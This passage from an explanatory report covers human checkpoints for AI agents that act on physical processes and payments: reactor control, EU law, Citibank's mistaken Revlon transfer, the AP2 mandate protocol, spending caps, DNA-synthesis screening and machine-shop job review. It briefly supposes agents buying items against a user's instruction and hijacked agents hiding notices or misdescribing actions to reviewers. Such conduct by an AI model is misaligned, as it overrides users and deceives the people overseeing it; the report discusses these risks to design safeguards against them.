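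CISA also recommends a way back to ordinary automation or manual operation, with thresholds for when to use it. Rosenthal's results suggest that switching to ordinary automation may reduce performance little in routine operation. In the three tests where the gate blocked nearly everything, the column was in effect running on ordinary control with a fixed target, and it performed at least as well as it did with the agent. But the agent's target can drift, so its last one may be part of the problem. Ordinary control should therefore return to a target that a person has approved. Manual operation is a realistic fallback only if operators still practise it, because automation erodes their skill.

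### Events faster than a person

The advice to keep a person in the loop can be dangerous to follow when an accident develops quickly. If a reactor will burst in 20 seconds, a system that waits for approval is more dangerous than one that acts without it. CISA gives delay as one reason for limiting AI control, since an AI system may not respond fast enough, but a person is often slower. The agencies also warn that a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

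The conflict mostly disappears if people make decisions at different times for different hazards. The boundaries in this table are rough and depend on how long the operator and the equipment actually take.

| Time until harm | What acts | Where a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to a few minutes | Interlock or relief valve | When setting the limits and testing the equipment |
| About ten minutes to an hour | Operator, with automatic shutdown if the response comes too late | After a clear alarm with a practised response |
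| Several hours or more | Agent, within approved limits | Before a new plan or a change of state |

An interlock acts in a second, but it carries out a decision a person made months earlier. The agent should have no part in that response, because even the fastest setting in OperAItor took about eight seconds per decision. Agents are better suited to slow problems, such as a heat exchanger that gradually gets dirty, where a person has time to read the proposal carefully.

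The middle row is the hardest to design for. An operator with 15 minutes can do useful work, but if an agent takes five minutes to generate a plan and five to explain it, the operator has only five left. Engineers can approve responses to known faults in advance, and ordinary software can carry out a rule such as "if the duty pump fails, start the spare" in seconds, without a language model. An agent is more useful when the fault is unfamiliar, but those are also the cases where its proposal most needs careful review. If there is no time for that review, the plant should shut down.

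### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. Providers must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that it postpones the chapter of the Act that contains Article 14. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products covered by other EU safety laws have until 2 August 2028. The law firm Freshfields lists critical infrastructure under the 2027 date and products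 such as machinery under the 2028 date.

Some agents in industrial plants may fall outside these duties. The Act's entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in services such as the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, which don't obviously include making acetone. The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, according to a European Parliament summary. An agent that only improves a plant's efficiency may not count as one, although it can still bring the plant close to a shutdown limit by setting a bad target.

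The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, as corrected, applies from 20 January 2027. Under it, machines whose behaviour evolves as they learn must not act beyond their defined task and range of movement, and people must be able to correct them at any time to keep them safe. The first requirement resembles an interlock and the second resembles supervision. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) treats machinery as a special case under the AI Act amendment, so a manufacturer needs to check whether the AI Act or the Machinery Regulation sets its duties for AI.

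Neither law specifies where the human check should go. Article 14 requires oversight that fits the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A manufacturer could try to comply by having a person approve every command, approve plans, or supervise with a stop button. The stop button could appear to meet the requirement but fail to protect a reactor that reaches its limit in seconds, because the supervisor might not press it in time.

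A manufacturer could also easily meet the duty concerning automation bias in a weak form, by adding a warning to the manual or a training session. But in the flight-simulator experiments, students who had learned about the bias still missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Stronger compliance would mean planting realistic faults in a simulator, measuring how many the operators catch in the time available, and crediting them in the safety calculation only for what they catch.

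## Payments: signed mandates, spending limits and Citibank's mistaken transfer

Payments have few safeguards like a reactor's relief valve, which opens when pressure gets too high, whatever the operator or the agent has done. Once money reaches an account at another bank, the sender usually needs the recipient's cooperation or a court order to get it back.

Payments matter here because they often trigger physical actions. When an agent pays for a reagent, someone in a warehouse packs it and a courier drives it to the laboratory. A workshop may cut metal to make a part the agent has paid for. The buyer may be able to dispute the charge later, but a refund doesn't undo the cutting. For most orders, the actuation boundary is roughly when the seller accepts the payment.

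Banks also have long experience with human checkpoints, and many require several people to approve a large transfer. Court records describe one expensive failure of this method in unusual detail.

### What Citibank meant to send

In 2020 Citibank was administering a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company, which meant collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. The facts appear in the trial court's 2021 decision and in the 2022 decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP*.

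On 11 August 2020, some of the lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares in a new one. For convenience, Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest that had built up, about $7.8 million. The principal, the sum Revlon had borrowed, was not due for another three years.

Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, made this simple payment awkward. The easiest, and perhaps only, way to make it was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. The software would then pay the lenders their interest, while staff diverted the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account", an internal Citibank account. Flexcube sent money out by default, so the principal would stay in the bank only if someone overrode the default correctly.

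Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to approve the transaction. A "maker" entered the payment, a "checker" reviewed it, and an "approver" gave final consent. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, a contractor in India, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware.

According to the trial court, the screen had three relevant fields, labelled PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND. Under the manual, staff had to enter the wash account in all three. The maker entered it only under PRINCIPAL, and the checker and the approver accepted this. All three people believed that filling in that field alone would keep the principal in the bank, which is a natural reading of the label. The approver wrote back that the principal was going to the wash account.

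Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue, but it didn't show the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so "yes" looked to the staff like the right answer. Citibank sent the lenders the interest and, out of its own money, the entire principal.

### Getting the money back

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked the lenders to return the principal. According to the law firm Choate (2022), lenders who had received about $385 million agreed, but others refused to return more than $500 million. They had a strong reason to keep the money, because Revlon was in such poor condition that shares in the loan were trading at 20% to 30% of face value.

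In February 2021 the trial court let the lenders keep the money, relying on a New York rule that can protect a creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a real debt. The Second Circuit overturned that judgment in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment, and it sent the case back to the trial court. Citibank settled with all ten lenders still in the dispute in December 2022, 28 months after the transfer, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

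### Three approvers and one false belief

All three looked for the wash account on the screen and found it, so none of them seems to have been careless in the usual sense. They failed because they shared a false belief about what the field did, and nothing on the screen gave them reason to doubt it.

Suppose that each of three reviewers misses one wrong payment in 10. If their errors are independent, all three miss 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that in 1% of wrong payments the screen misleads all three in the same way. The share that gets through is then

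0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.011,

or about 11 in 1,000. A fourth reviewer at the same screen would only reduce that to about 10 in 1,000. The pairs in the flight simulator had a similar problem, since both students relied on one monitoring aid.

A different source of information would have helped far more than another pair of eyes. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough money for the interest, so software could have checked that

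money leaving the bank ≤ money received from the borrower for this payment.

The payment fails the check, with about $900 million on the left and about $8 million on the right. The check would also stop some legitimate payments, because banks sometimes advance their own money deliberately. But the person reviewing a stopped payment would see the two totals side by side and could spot an error without knowing anything about the FRONT and FUND fields.

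An agent could easily take over the maker's job. If it fills in the form and writes "principal stays in the bank" in its summary, the checker and the approver are in the same position as Citibank's staff. The approval screen should therefore show the total leaving the bank and who receives it, without relying on the agent's description.

### Signing the final checkout

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies this idea to shopping. Google introduced it in 2025 as a common set of rules for agents, shops and payment companies. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, is built around mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If anyone alters the signed text, the signature no longer matches it.

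Suppose a researcher asks an agent to buy a box of pipette tips. With the researcher present, the purchase works like this:

1. The shop prepares the final checkout, with the items and the price (48 euros here), and signs it.
2. The agent prepares two mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment. Both contain a code computed from the shop's signed checkout, so they can't serve for a different one.
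3. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet app, shows the purchase to the researcher, who signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment. If the mandate is valid, the provider releases a credential for this purchase.
5. The shop checks that the researcher signed the same checkout that it issued, and its payment processor takes the money.

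The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which can later serve as evidence in a dispute.

This is per-action approval with a good description of the action. The shop fixes the price before the researcher signs, and the agent can't change it afterwards. The trusted surface isn't allowed to use a language model, so the agent doesn't control what the researcher reads. According to the specification, an ordinary online checkout can often replace these steps when the person is present, because the person still sees and approves the final purchase.

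### Signing the limits and leaving

AP2 is more useful when the person is absent. Before going home, the researcher might authorise "pipette tips of this size, from one of these two shops, for at most 50 euros". The trusted surface shows these constraints, and the researcher signs them as "open" mandates, which don't specify a particular checkout. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it completes the purchase by signing "closed" mandates with its own key. The open mandates identify that key, so another agent can't use them. The shop and the payment companies receive both the researcher's signed limits and the agent's signed purchase.

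| Party | Person present | Person absent |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted surface | Shows the final checkout and obtains the signature | Shows the constraints and obtains the signature |
| Credential provider | Checks that the payment mandate is valid and that the agent may use this means of payment | Also checks that the payment meets the constraints |
| Shop | Checks that the approved checkout is the one it issued | Also checks that the checkout meets the constraints |
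| Payment processor | Checks that the credential is for this checkout | The same |

The specification requires ordinary, predictable code to perform all these checks, even at a company that uses a language model to talk to the agent. It treats the agent as a potential attacker.

Articles from 2025 use older names for the mandates. The cart mandate, which the user signed for a particular basket of goods, is roughly today's closed checkout mandate. The intent mandate, which set out what an absent user wanted, is roughly the open one.

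The open mandate is a standing rule with a very narrow scope, which avoids some of the trouble people have in writing broad ones. It covers one task, and the specification recommends that it expire as soon as the agent could reasonably have finished. The agent may not present an open mandate again unless the shop or payment company has rejected the previous attempt. Without this restriction, the agent could buy several boxes of pipette tips with one permission. But the restriction applies to the agent, which is the least trusted party in the design, so a credential provider would be wise to keep its own list of used mandates.

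The parties in the table also don't check each other's understanding of what the researcher wanted. The agent translates the request into constraints before anyone signs, and AP2 leaves that step outside its scope. If the agent writes "200 µl tips" when the researcher needs 20 µl ones, and the researcher signs without noticing, every later check will confirm the wrong order, just as several approvals at Citibank rested on one mistake. Only the researcher's review on the trusted surface tests whether the constraints match what they wanted, so that surface should show the constraints in plain words next to the original request.

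### A limit on each purchase and a limit on the total

Payment is well suited to numerical limits, but the choice of limit matters. Suppose a laboratory's wallet lets an agent spend up to 50 euros per purchase without asking, with no limit on the total. The agent can make 40 purchases of 50 euros in a month and spend

40 × 50 = 2,000 euros

without breaking the rule. A faulty agent might do this by ordering the same item again whenever a confirmation fails to arrive. An attacker might do it deliberately, after learning where the limit is.

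With a monthly cap of 200 euros as well, the first four purchases go through and the wallet refuses the fifth. The most the laboratory can lose in a month falls from 2,000 euros to 200, and nobody has had to review a purchase. The wallet checks that

spent this month + reserved for orders in progress + new purchase ≤ 200.

The middle term is a reservation, like the room in the tank that an agent reserves before starting its pump.

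As with the tank, a total that resets at a fixed time would let an agent spend up to the cap just before the reset and again just after it. A rolling total of the past 30 days prevents this. The cap also has to apply to the combined spending of all the laboratory's agents.

A spending cap requires a running total across all shops, which a single shop can't keep because it sees only its own sales. To protect privacy, AP2 shows each party only the constraints it needs. The credential provider is the natural place for the cap because each payment needs a credential from it. If the agent can choose among several providers, the laboratory needs to keep its own total.

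When the cap blocks a purchase the laboratory needs, a person can approve the purchase or raise the cap. This is a good time for a review because it happens rarely and the reviewer can see the month's purchases together, which makes four identical orders much easier to question than the fourth order alone.

A spending cap protects the budget but does little to limit physical danger, since a bottle of acid and a bottle of bleach cost a few euros each. A laboratory therefore needs separate limits on what an agent may buy, and a cheap but hazardous order should go to a person even if most of the 200 euros remains.

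### New payees

A first payment to a new payee is another good reason to involve a person. Thieves usually need the money to go to an account the victim hasn't paid before, whereas much of a laboratory's spending goes to the same suppliers every month. If an agent makes 200 payments a month and six go to new payees, a reviewer can look up the company behind each of those six, which nobody would do for all 200.

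The software should identify a payee by account number as well as by name. In one common fraud, a criminal poses as a known supplier and announces new bank details. An agent that reads invoices is exposed to this fraud because the false details can arrive in a document that looks routine. The software should therefore treat a familiar name with an unfamiliar account number as a new payee. Online marketplaces need similar care, because the laboratory may pay a familiar marketplace for goods from a seller it has never used.

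Banks can also check whether the payee's name matches the account. Britain's largest banking groups introduced this check in 2020. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade association, losses to scams in which people are tricked into sending money were about £421 million that year, £583 million in 2021 and £460 million in 2023. Losses might have been larger without the check, but these totals don't suggest that it stops most fraud by itself. It doesn't stop a swindler who uses a real name, and some victims ignore a mismatch because the swindler has told them to expect it.

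General warnings are probably even weaker. Citibank's staff answered "yes" to an accurate warning that "Funds will be sent out of the bank", which is true of nearly every payment, and the Claude Code testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. Neither case involved fraud, but both suggest that a warning has to tell the reader something unexpected. For example, a reviewer could act on "You have never paid this account, and it is not the one on this supplier's last 12 invoices".

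### A delay before the money leaves

In a delayed release, software accepts the payment but holds it for a fixed time, during which someone can cancel it. This recreates for money what a slow heating plate provides naturally, a period between the instruction and the harm. A rough formula for the benefit is

share of wrong payments stopped = share discovered during the delay × share cancelled in time.

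Citibank discovered its mistake within a day, so holding exceptionally large transfers overnight might well have stopped this one before it led to a lawsuit. The hold would have helped only if the routine that exposed the error also covered payments on hold. Without new information, the wrong payment would still have gone out, a day later.

A useful delay therefore comes with a notice to someone who didn't approve the payment, sent through a channel the agent can't alter. The notice might list the payee, the amount and the month's total. If only the agent receives the notice, an attacker who controls the agent can hide it.

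There is little direct evidence that delays reduce fraud. Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a payment for up to three extra days when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. But Britain also began requiring banks to reimburse many victims of these scams that same month, so the national totals don't isolate the effect of the delays. None of this evidence comes from purchases by agents, which may behave differently from frightened or hurried people. An agent can wait without becoming impatient, but it can also retry with another card unless the spending cap covers both.

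Delaying payments can also hold up work, since a laboratory may need a replacement part that day. It makes sense to delay payments that are large or go to new payees, and to let small repeat orders through. Many delayed orders will arrive little or no later. If the agent orders at 11 pm and the warehouse opens at 8 am, the laboratory can hold the payment until morning and still get the goods on the same day.

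### Authorised, delivered and wrong

These controls work well against theft and overspending, but they do less to stop an agent from buying the wrong thing within its limits. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives the example of a family holiday with a budget of $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer without checked bags from the airline's own agent. It is authorized to make every payment, and every seller provides what it sold.

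Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a simpler failure. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the AI company has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment company has a record of the charge. All three records can be accurate, yet nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The shop may have accepted a login permission that the user gave weeks earlier for another purpose.

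Signed mandates could prevent the shirt purchase if the shop required one, because the agent would have none to show. They wouldn't prevent the bad holiday unless the user had thought to specify the dates, distance and bags. Wagman suggests adding conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That condition is useful because software can often check it, and it brings in the user just before the choice becomes hard to undo. A condition such as "choose a hotel we would like" is much harder to enforce.

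OpenAI was more cautious with ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, which requires the user to approve every purchase. Wagman expects that safeguard to disappear and argues that it should, because an agent that always asks for approval only speeds up checkout. The argument is stronger for a business with thousands of small orders than for a family that books one holiday a year. Approving three bookings takes a few minutes, and someone who sees them together has a fair chance of noticing that one is for the wrong weekend.

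### Who pays for the wrong purchase

In late 2026, banks, card companies and consumer advocates disagreed about who should bear losses from AI agents' mistakes. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that US law doesn't hold an agent legally responsible. The loss therefore has to fall on the user, the AI company, the seller or a payment company.

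Several large American banks want customers to be responsible for what their agents do, or want to keep outside agents out of accounts. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers can still share some account information. JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents while it built its own protections. Bank of America wanted a person to approve money leaving an account, and was limiting access until it was clear who is liable for payments an AI authorises. In November, Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, writes that the banks' message applies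 even if someone hacks the agent.

The banks reasonably argue that they didn't choose the agent, can't inspect it and may never see the customer's instructions. But they also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu cites an estimate that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. If agents made them pay 3% on that money, it would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. Requiring a person to approve every withdrawal would prevent some fraud, but it would also slow down an agent that moves savings to an account with a better rate.

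The card networks have concentrated on evidence of what the consumer authorised. EMVCo, a standards body that the major card networks own, is developing a shared record of that authorisation, which shops and payment companies could consult before, during and after a purchase (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). This record could settle the dispute over the shirt, because it would contain the instruction not to buy. For the holiday, it might prove only that the user set a budget of $5,000 and the agent kept to it, which would not settle who should pay.

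Consumer advocates object to making the user bear the loss. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* warns that agents get more data, trust and access with "even less responsibility". At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI companies should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). That rule would cover the shirt example, but the holiday example is harder because the AI company could reply that the user never mentioned the beach.

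In a survey reported by PYMNTS, 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% said they would let it authorise payments.

A shopper's current rights depend partly on the card. US law generally lets credit card holders dispute goods that weren't delivered as agreed, while debit card protections mainly cover unauthorised transfers and processing errors. Neither protection fits a purchase that the user authorised in general terms and the seller delivered correctly. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect such cases to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. According to Fortune, it wouldn't expressly require evidence that links the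 records of all the companies involved.

Wagman suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made companies that hadn't adopted chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. For agents, this principle would probably divide losses by type of error. The card issuer can enforce a monthly cap most cheaply, so it should pay if it accepts charges beyond the cap. The AI company is best placed to fix a model that misreads "this weekend". A user who signs a clearly displayed wrong date has a weaker claim, though the designer of the screen may share the blame if most people would have missed the error.

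How losses are allocated affects where checkpoints go, because companies tend to invest in preventing losses they have to pay for. If customers bear every loss, banks have less reason to build cumulative caps and delayed release for agents, which customers can't easily build themselves. AI companies that had to bear every loss might protect themselves by asking for approval of every purchase. People would then learn to approve without reading, and the company could cite each click as consent.

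## Fabrication: screening orders for synthetic DNA and releasing machine jobs

When an agent orders something that hasn't been made yet, the supplier can refuse the job even if the buyer has approved and paid for it. This puts a checkpoint outside the agent's own organisation, where the agent can't change the settings or write the reviewer's summary. The supplier's staff are also less likely than the buyer's colleagues to share the buyer's mistaken assumptions. But they know less about what the buyer needs, and the supplier earns nothing from an order it refuses.

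Makers of synthetic DNA have a well-developed version of this check. A customer sends a sequence of nucleotides (DNA's building blocks), and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. Most customers want it for ordinary research, but in theory someone could order sequences to recreate a dangerous pathogen. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), researchers demonstrated the risk in 2002 by making poliovirus chemically, and by the mid-2000s private organisations had developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily.

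### How a supplier screens an order

Software first compares the ordered sequence with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The US *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Federal Register, 2023) starts with organisms and toxins that the law already regulates, and recommends adding every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity as knowledge and screening methods improve.

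The supplier also verifies the customer by checking that the person and institution exist and could plausibly use what they have ordered. If the software flags the sequence, a specialist reviews the sequence and the customer together and decides whether to release the order, ask for more information, or refuse and report it.

Many flags are correct even though the order is harmless. For example, a vaccine laboratory may need a gene from the virus its vaccine targets. Better software can't remove these flags, so someone has to judge whether the customer has a good reason for the order. People are better suited to that judgment than to checking whether two long sequences match.

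A university may have passed customer verification years before it gave an AI agent access to its account. The check then shows that the university is genuine, but not that anyone there wants the sequence the agent ordered. An agent can also write a plausible justification within seconds. For a flagged order, the supplier should therefore contact a named scientist, using contact details it already holds rather than those in the order.

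### The reviewer's workload

Suppliers publish little about how many orders they flag or how long a review takes, for both commercial and security reasons. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. One target is "strategic ambiguity", meaning enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. Detailed figures from each supplier would make that uncertainty harder to maintain.

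The workload can still be estimated from assumptions:

hours of review = orders × share flagged × hours per flagged order.

Suppose a supplier receives 10,000 orders a month, flags 1% of them and spends half an hour reviewing each flagged order. The reviews take 50 hours a month, which one specialist can manage comfortably. If the supplier flags 5%, they take 250 hours, more than one full-time job, and the supplier will be tempted to shorten each review.

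The harder problem is that flagged orders are rarely dangerous. If 1 order in 100,000 is dangerous and the software flags every one, the reviewer in the first case sees a dangerous order once every ten months, among 1,000 flags, which encourages rubber-stamping. Holding a harmless order spoils nothing, but it may delay a research project for days. Monrad and colleagues also list low cost and little friction for legitimate customers as a target.

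Test orders can counter the reviewer's habit. With one convincing test a month, the reviewer in this example would see ten planted dangerous orders for every real one. The supplier would also learn the reviewer's catch rate, though a few tests would give only a rough estimate. A reviewer who catches only half of dangerous orders passes a single test half the time, but passes ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. A reviewer who catches 90% fails at least one of ten tests about two-thirds of the time, so penalising reviewers for a single failure would penalise many good ones.

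Two more of the 2030 targets are that over 80% of companies screen both orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the 90% refers to companies that screen, both targets could be met with about 72% of all companies screening and correctly identifying these sequences. Those companies could handle a much higher share of orders if they include the large suppliers.

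### What the law requires in late 2026

The United States is moving from voluntary screening towards enforceable rules, but only for part of the market. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on DNA and RNA orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

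To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a verified screener, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screeners and run test attacks on them and on suppliers. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will publish the list of certified suppliers.

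The independent tests are the main improvement. The policy replaces a 2024 framework that also tied screening to federal funding but relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Suppliers' duties under that framework were a public or written attestation, screening of orders, checks on customers who ordered sequences of concern, reporting, record-keeping and information security (Center for Health Security, 2025). A supplier could attest to all of this in good faith and still miss many sequences of concern.

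The penalties fall mainly on buyers. NTI notes that a funding recipient that commits a violation can immediately lose its funding and be barred from federal funding for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A university that lets agents order DNA therefore has a strong reason to restrict the agents to certified suppliers, and software can enforce that restriction with a simple list.

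| Where | Position in late 2026 | Duty to screen | Duty to keep records |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, purchases by recipients of federal life sciences funding | New policy, in full force from October 2027 | Suppliers that want to sell to these buyers | The same suppliers, for at least eight years |
| US, other purchases | Outside the policy; bills before Congress | None under the policy | None under the policy |
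| United Kingdom | Government guidance for users and providers | None under the guidance | None under the guidance |
| European Union | Proposed regulation | Depends on national rules, where they exist | Depends on national rules, where they exist |

In June 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that some suppliers screened every order, although no law required it. The new US policy encourages screening for private purchases but doesn't enforce it. NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost, and that a later administration could revise the policy. NTI wants Congress to merge two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier, with binding rules from the Commerce Department within a year.

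The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* aims to reduce deliberate and accidental misuse while supporting legitimate work. It addresses buyers as well as suppliers. Guidance can recommend a check, but a supplier doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it.

The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) describes national screening rules in the EU as "divergent or absent", which raises costs and weakens prevention. The Commission proposes replacing them with common rules. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, these would include screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European Biotech Directive* reports that in June 2026 the member states agreed their position on a companion directive but had only begun discussing the proposed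 regulation.

American rules may have some effect abroad before then. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the US market, without any treaty. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the rules meant to control them.

### Looking beyond one supplier's orders

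A supplier normally sees only its own orders. The simplest remedy is to keep records that investigators can later combine. In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory record-keeping as well as mandatory screening. Records help when no single order looked worrying at the time, but mostly after the fact. They make it easier to find whoever was responsible and may deter some people, but they don't stop an order from being shipped.

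Storing the sequences costs little, because ten thousand orders a month, each with 1,500 letters, come to about 1.4 gigabytes of text over eight years, which fits on a memory stick. Securing them costs more, because they may include unpublished drug candidates that a competitor would like to see. A database combining all suppliers' orders would be a much more attractive target than any one supplier's files.

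Cryptography can reduce this conflict by letting two parties compare sequences without showing them to each other. One method works like this:

1. The supplier converts a sequence into a number *h*, chooses a random secret number *r* and sends *h*^*r* to a screening service.
2. The service raises this to the power of its own secret number *k* and returns *h*^(*rk*).
3. The supplier removes *r*, which leaves *h*^*k*, and looks for it in a list of concern whose entries the service has already raised to the power *k*.

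The calculation keeps only remainders after division by a very large prime number, which makes it impractical to reverse. This hides the sequence from the service and the list from the supplier. Suppliers could use similar methods to compare records with one another.

Someone who can see the orders and customers still has to review each match, so the few orders that need review lose some confidentiality while ordinary orders stay protected. Comparing more records also produces more coincidental matches, since many laboratories have good reasons to buy related genes from several companies. Suppliers would need to agree on who reviews the matches and who pays for the work.

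Unlike suppliers, customers can see everything they have bought. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), provides guidance under which both customers and suppliers check who receives the material and record transfers. A laboratory could use its purchasing and delivery data to extend a record like the consent ledger to every agent and supplier.

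The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026), an EU advisory body, goes further in its opinion on the Biotech Act. It recommends licensing the users who may receive products of concern, much as governments control the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Like a standing rule, a licence allows part of the check to happen before an order arrives, but someone still has to review unusual orders. Licensing also adds paperwork, which will burden small laboratories more than large companies.

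NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. Suppliers could use such a watermark to learn where a design came from, which would help when an agent gives a vague account of it. They would still need the other checks, because a watermark can't show that a design is safe.

The value of screening depends partly on its cost. The open letter's signatories call it one of the "least disruptive" biosecurity measures, while NTI notes that companies that screen have had to compete with others that don't. Requiring every supplier to screen would remove that disadvantage, though customers would probably pay some of the cost. RAND, an American research organisation, compares options for EU screening rules using a single model that weighs costs to suppliers against benefits to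 society.

### Machine jobs in a workshop

An agent that designs a metal bracket faces different checks. A workshop might make the bracket on a milling machine, which cuts a solid block with a spinning tool. The machine follows a list of movement commands. For example, `G1 X50 Z-5 F200` moves the tool in a straight line to a point 50 mm along and 5 mm below the top of the block, at 200 mm a minute. If the agent writes `Z-50` by mistake, the tool will head for a depth of 50 mm, possibly going through the block and into whatever holds it.

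Workshops can check a machine job in three stages. Simulation software draws the tool's path and shows what the tool would remove or hit. An operator then sets up the machine and releases the job. The machine makes one part, and someone measures it before the machine makes the rest.

Simulation depends on an accurate model of the machine. If the model includes the clamps, the software can detect a tool heading for them, but it can't detect that the operator has fitted a longer tool than the program expects. The trapped-ion filter had a similar limitation with devices it didn't simulate. The operator can see the real tool and clamps before releasing the job, and so can catch mismatches that even a perfect simulation of the program would miss.

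The operator also needs time to react. A machine that moves at 20 metres a minute between cuts crosses 100 mm in 0.3 seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it. Many machines let the operator limit these movements to a small percentage of full speed. At 5%, the same movement takes six seconds. Operators can also run the program above the block, without cutting anything, or advance it one line at a time. These methods make supervision practical only while the machine runs slowly, so they suit the first run of a new program better than repeat runs.

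First-part inspection limits how much work a mistake can ruin. Suppose the workshop needs 200 brackets that take ten minutes each, and the program drills a hole 2 mm from the right place. An inspector who measures the first bracket finds the error after ten minutes of machine time. Without that check, the error could spoil the whole batch, or about 33 hours of work. The check is also a good use of a person's attention, because one careful measurement informs the decision to make the other 199 brackets.

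| Error | Simulation | Operator's release | First-part inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool would hit a clamp | Catches it if the model includes the clamp | May catch it in a slow run | Too late |
| The hole is 2 mm out of place | Catches it if someone compares the result with the design | Unlikely to catch it | Catches it |
| The operator has fitted the wrong tool | Misses it | Catches it if the operator checks the tool | May catch it, if nothing has broken |
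| The tool wears down after 80 parts | Usually misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The agent misunderstood the size needed | Misses it | Misses it unless the operator knows the purpose | Misses it if the drawing has the same error |

Tool wear requires further measurements during the batch. A fault that affects 1 part in 50 at random also has only a 2% chance of appearing in the first one. The misunderstood size is the more troubling case for agents, because an agent that writes both the drawing and the program can put the same error in both, and the part will then pass an inspection against the drawing. To catch this, someone has to compare the part with the original request or, better, try it where it has to fit.

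There is little good evidence on how often language models make each of these errors in machine-tool or printer programs, and even less on who catches them. Researchers could study detection by planting known errors in programs, sending the programs through all three stages, and recording which stage caught each error, along with any false stops.

Checks are harder to see when an outside workshop makes the parts. An agent may upload a design, pay and hear nothing more until 200 brackets arrive. The buyer can ask for the first part, or its measurements, before the workshop makes the rest. The workshop may also have questions, for example about a wall that looks too thin. Questions about strength, material or purpose should go to a person, because if the agent answers them all, the buyer won't hear an experienced outsider's doubts.

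### Before making or before shipping

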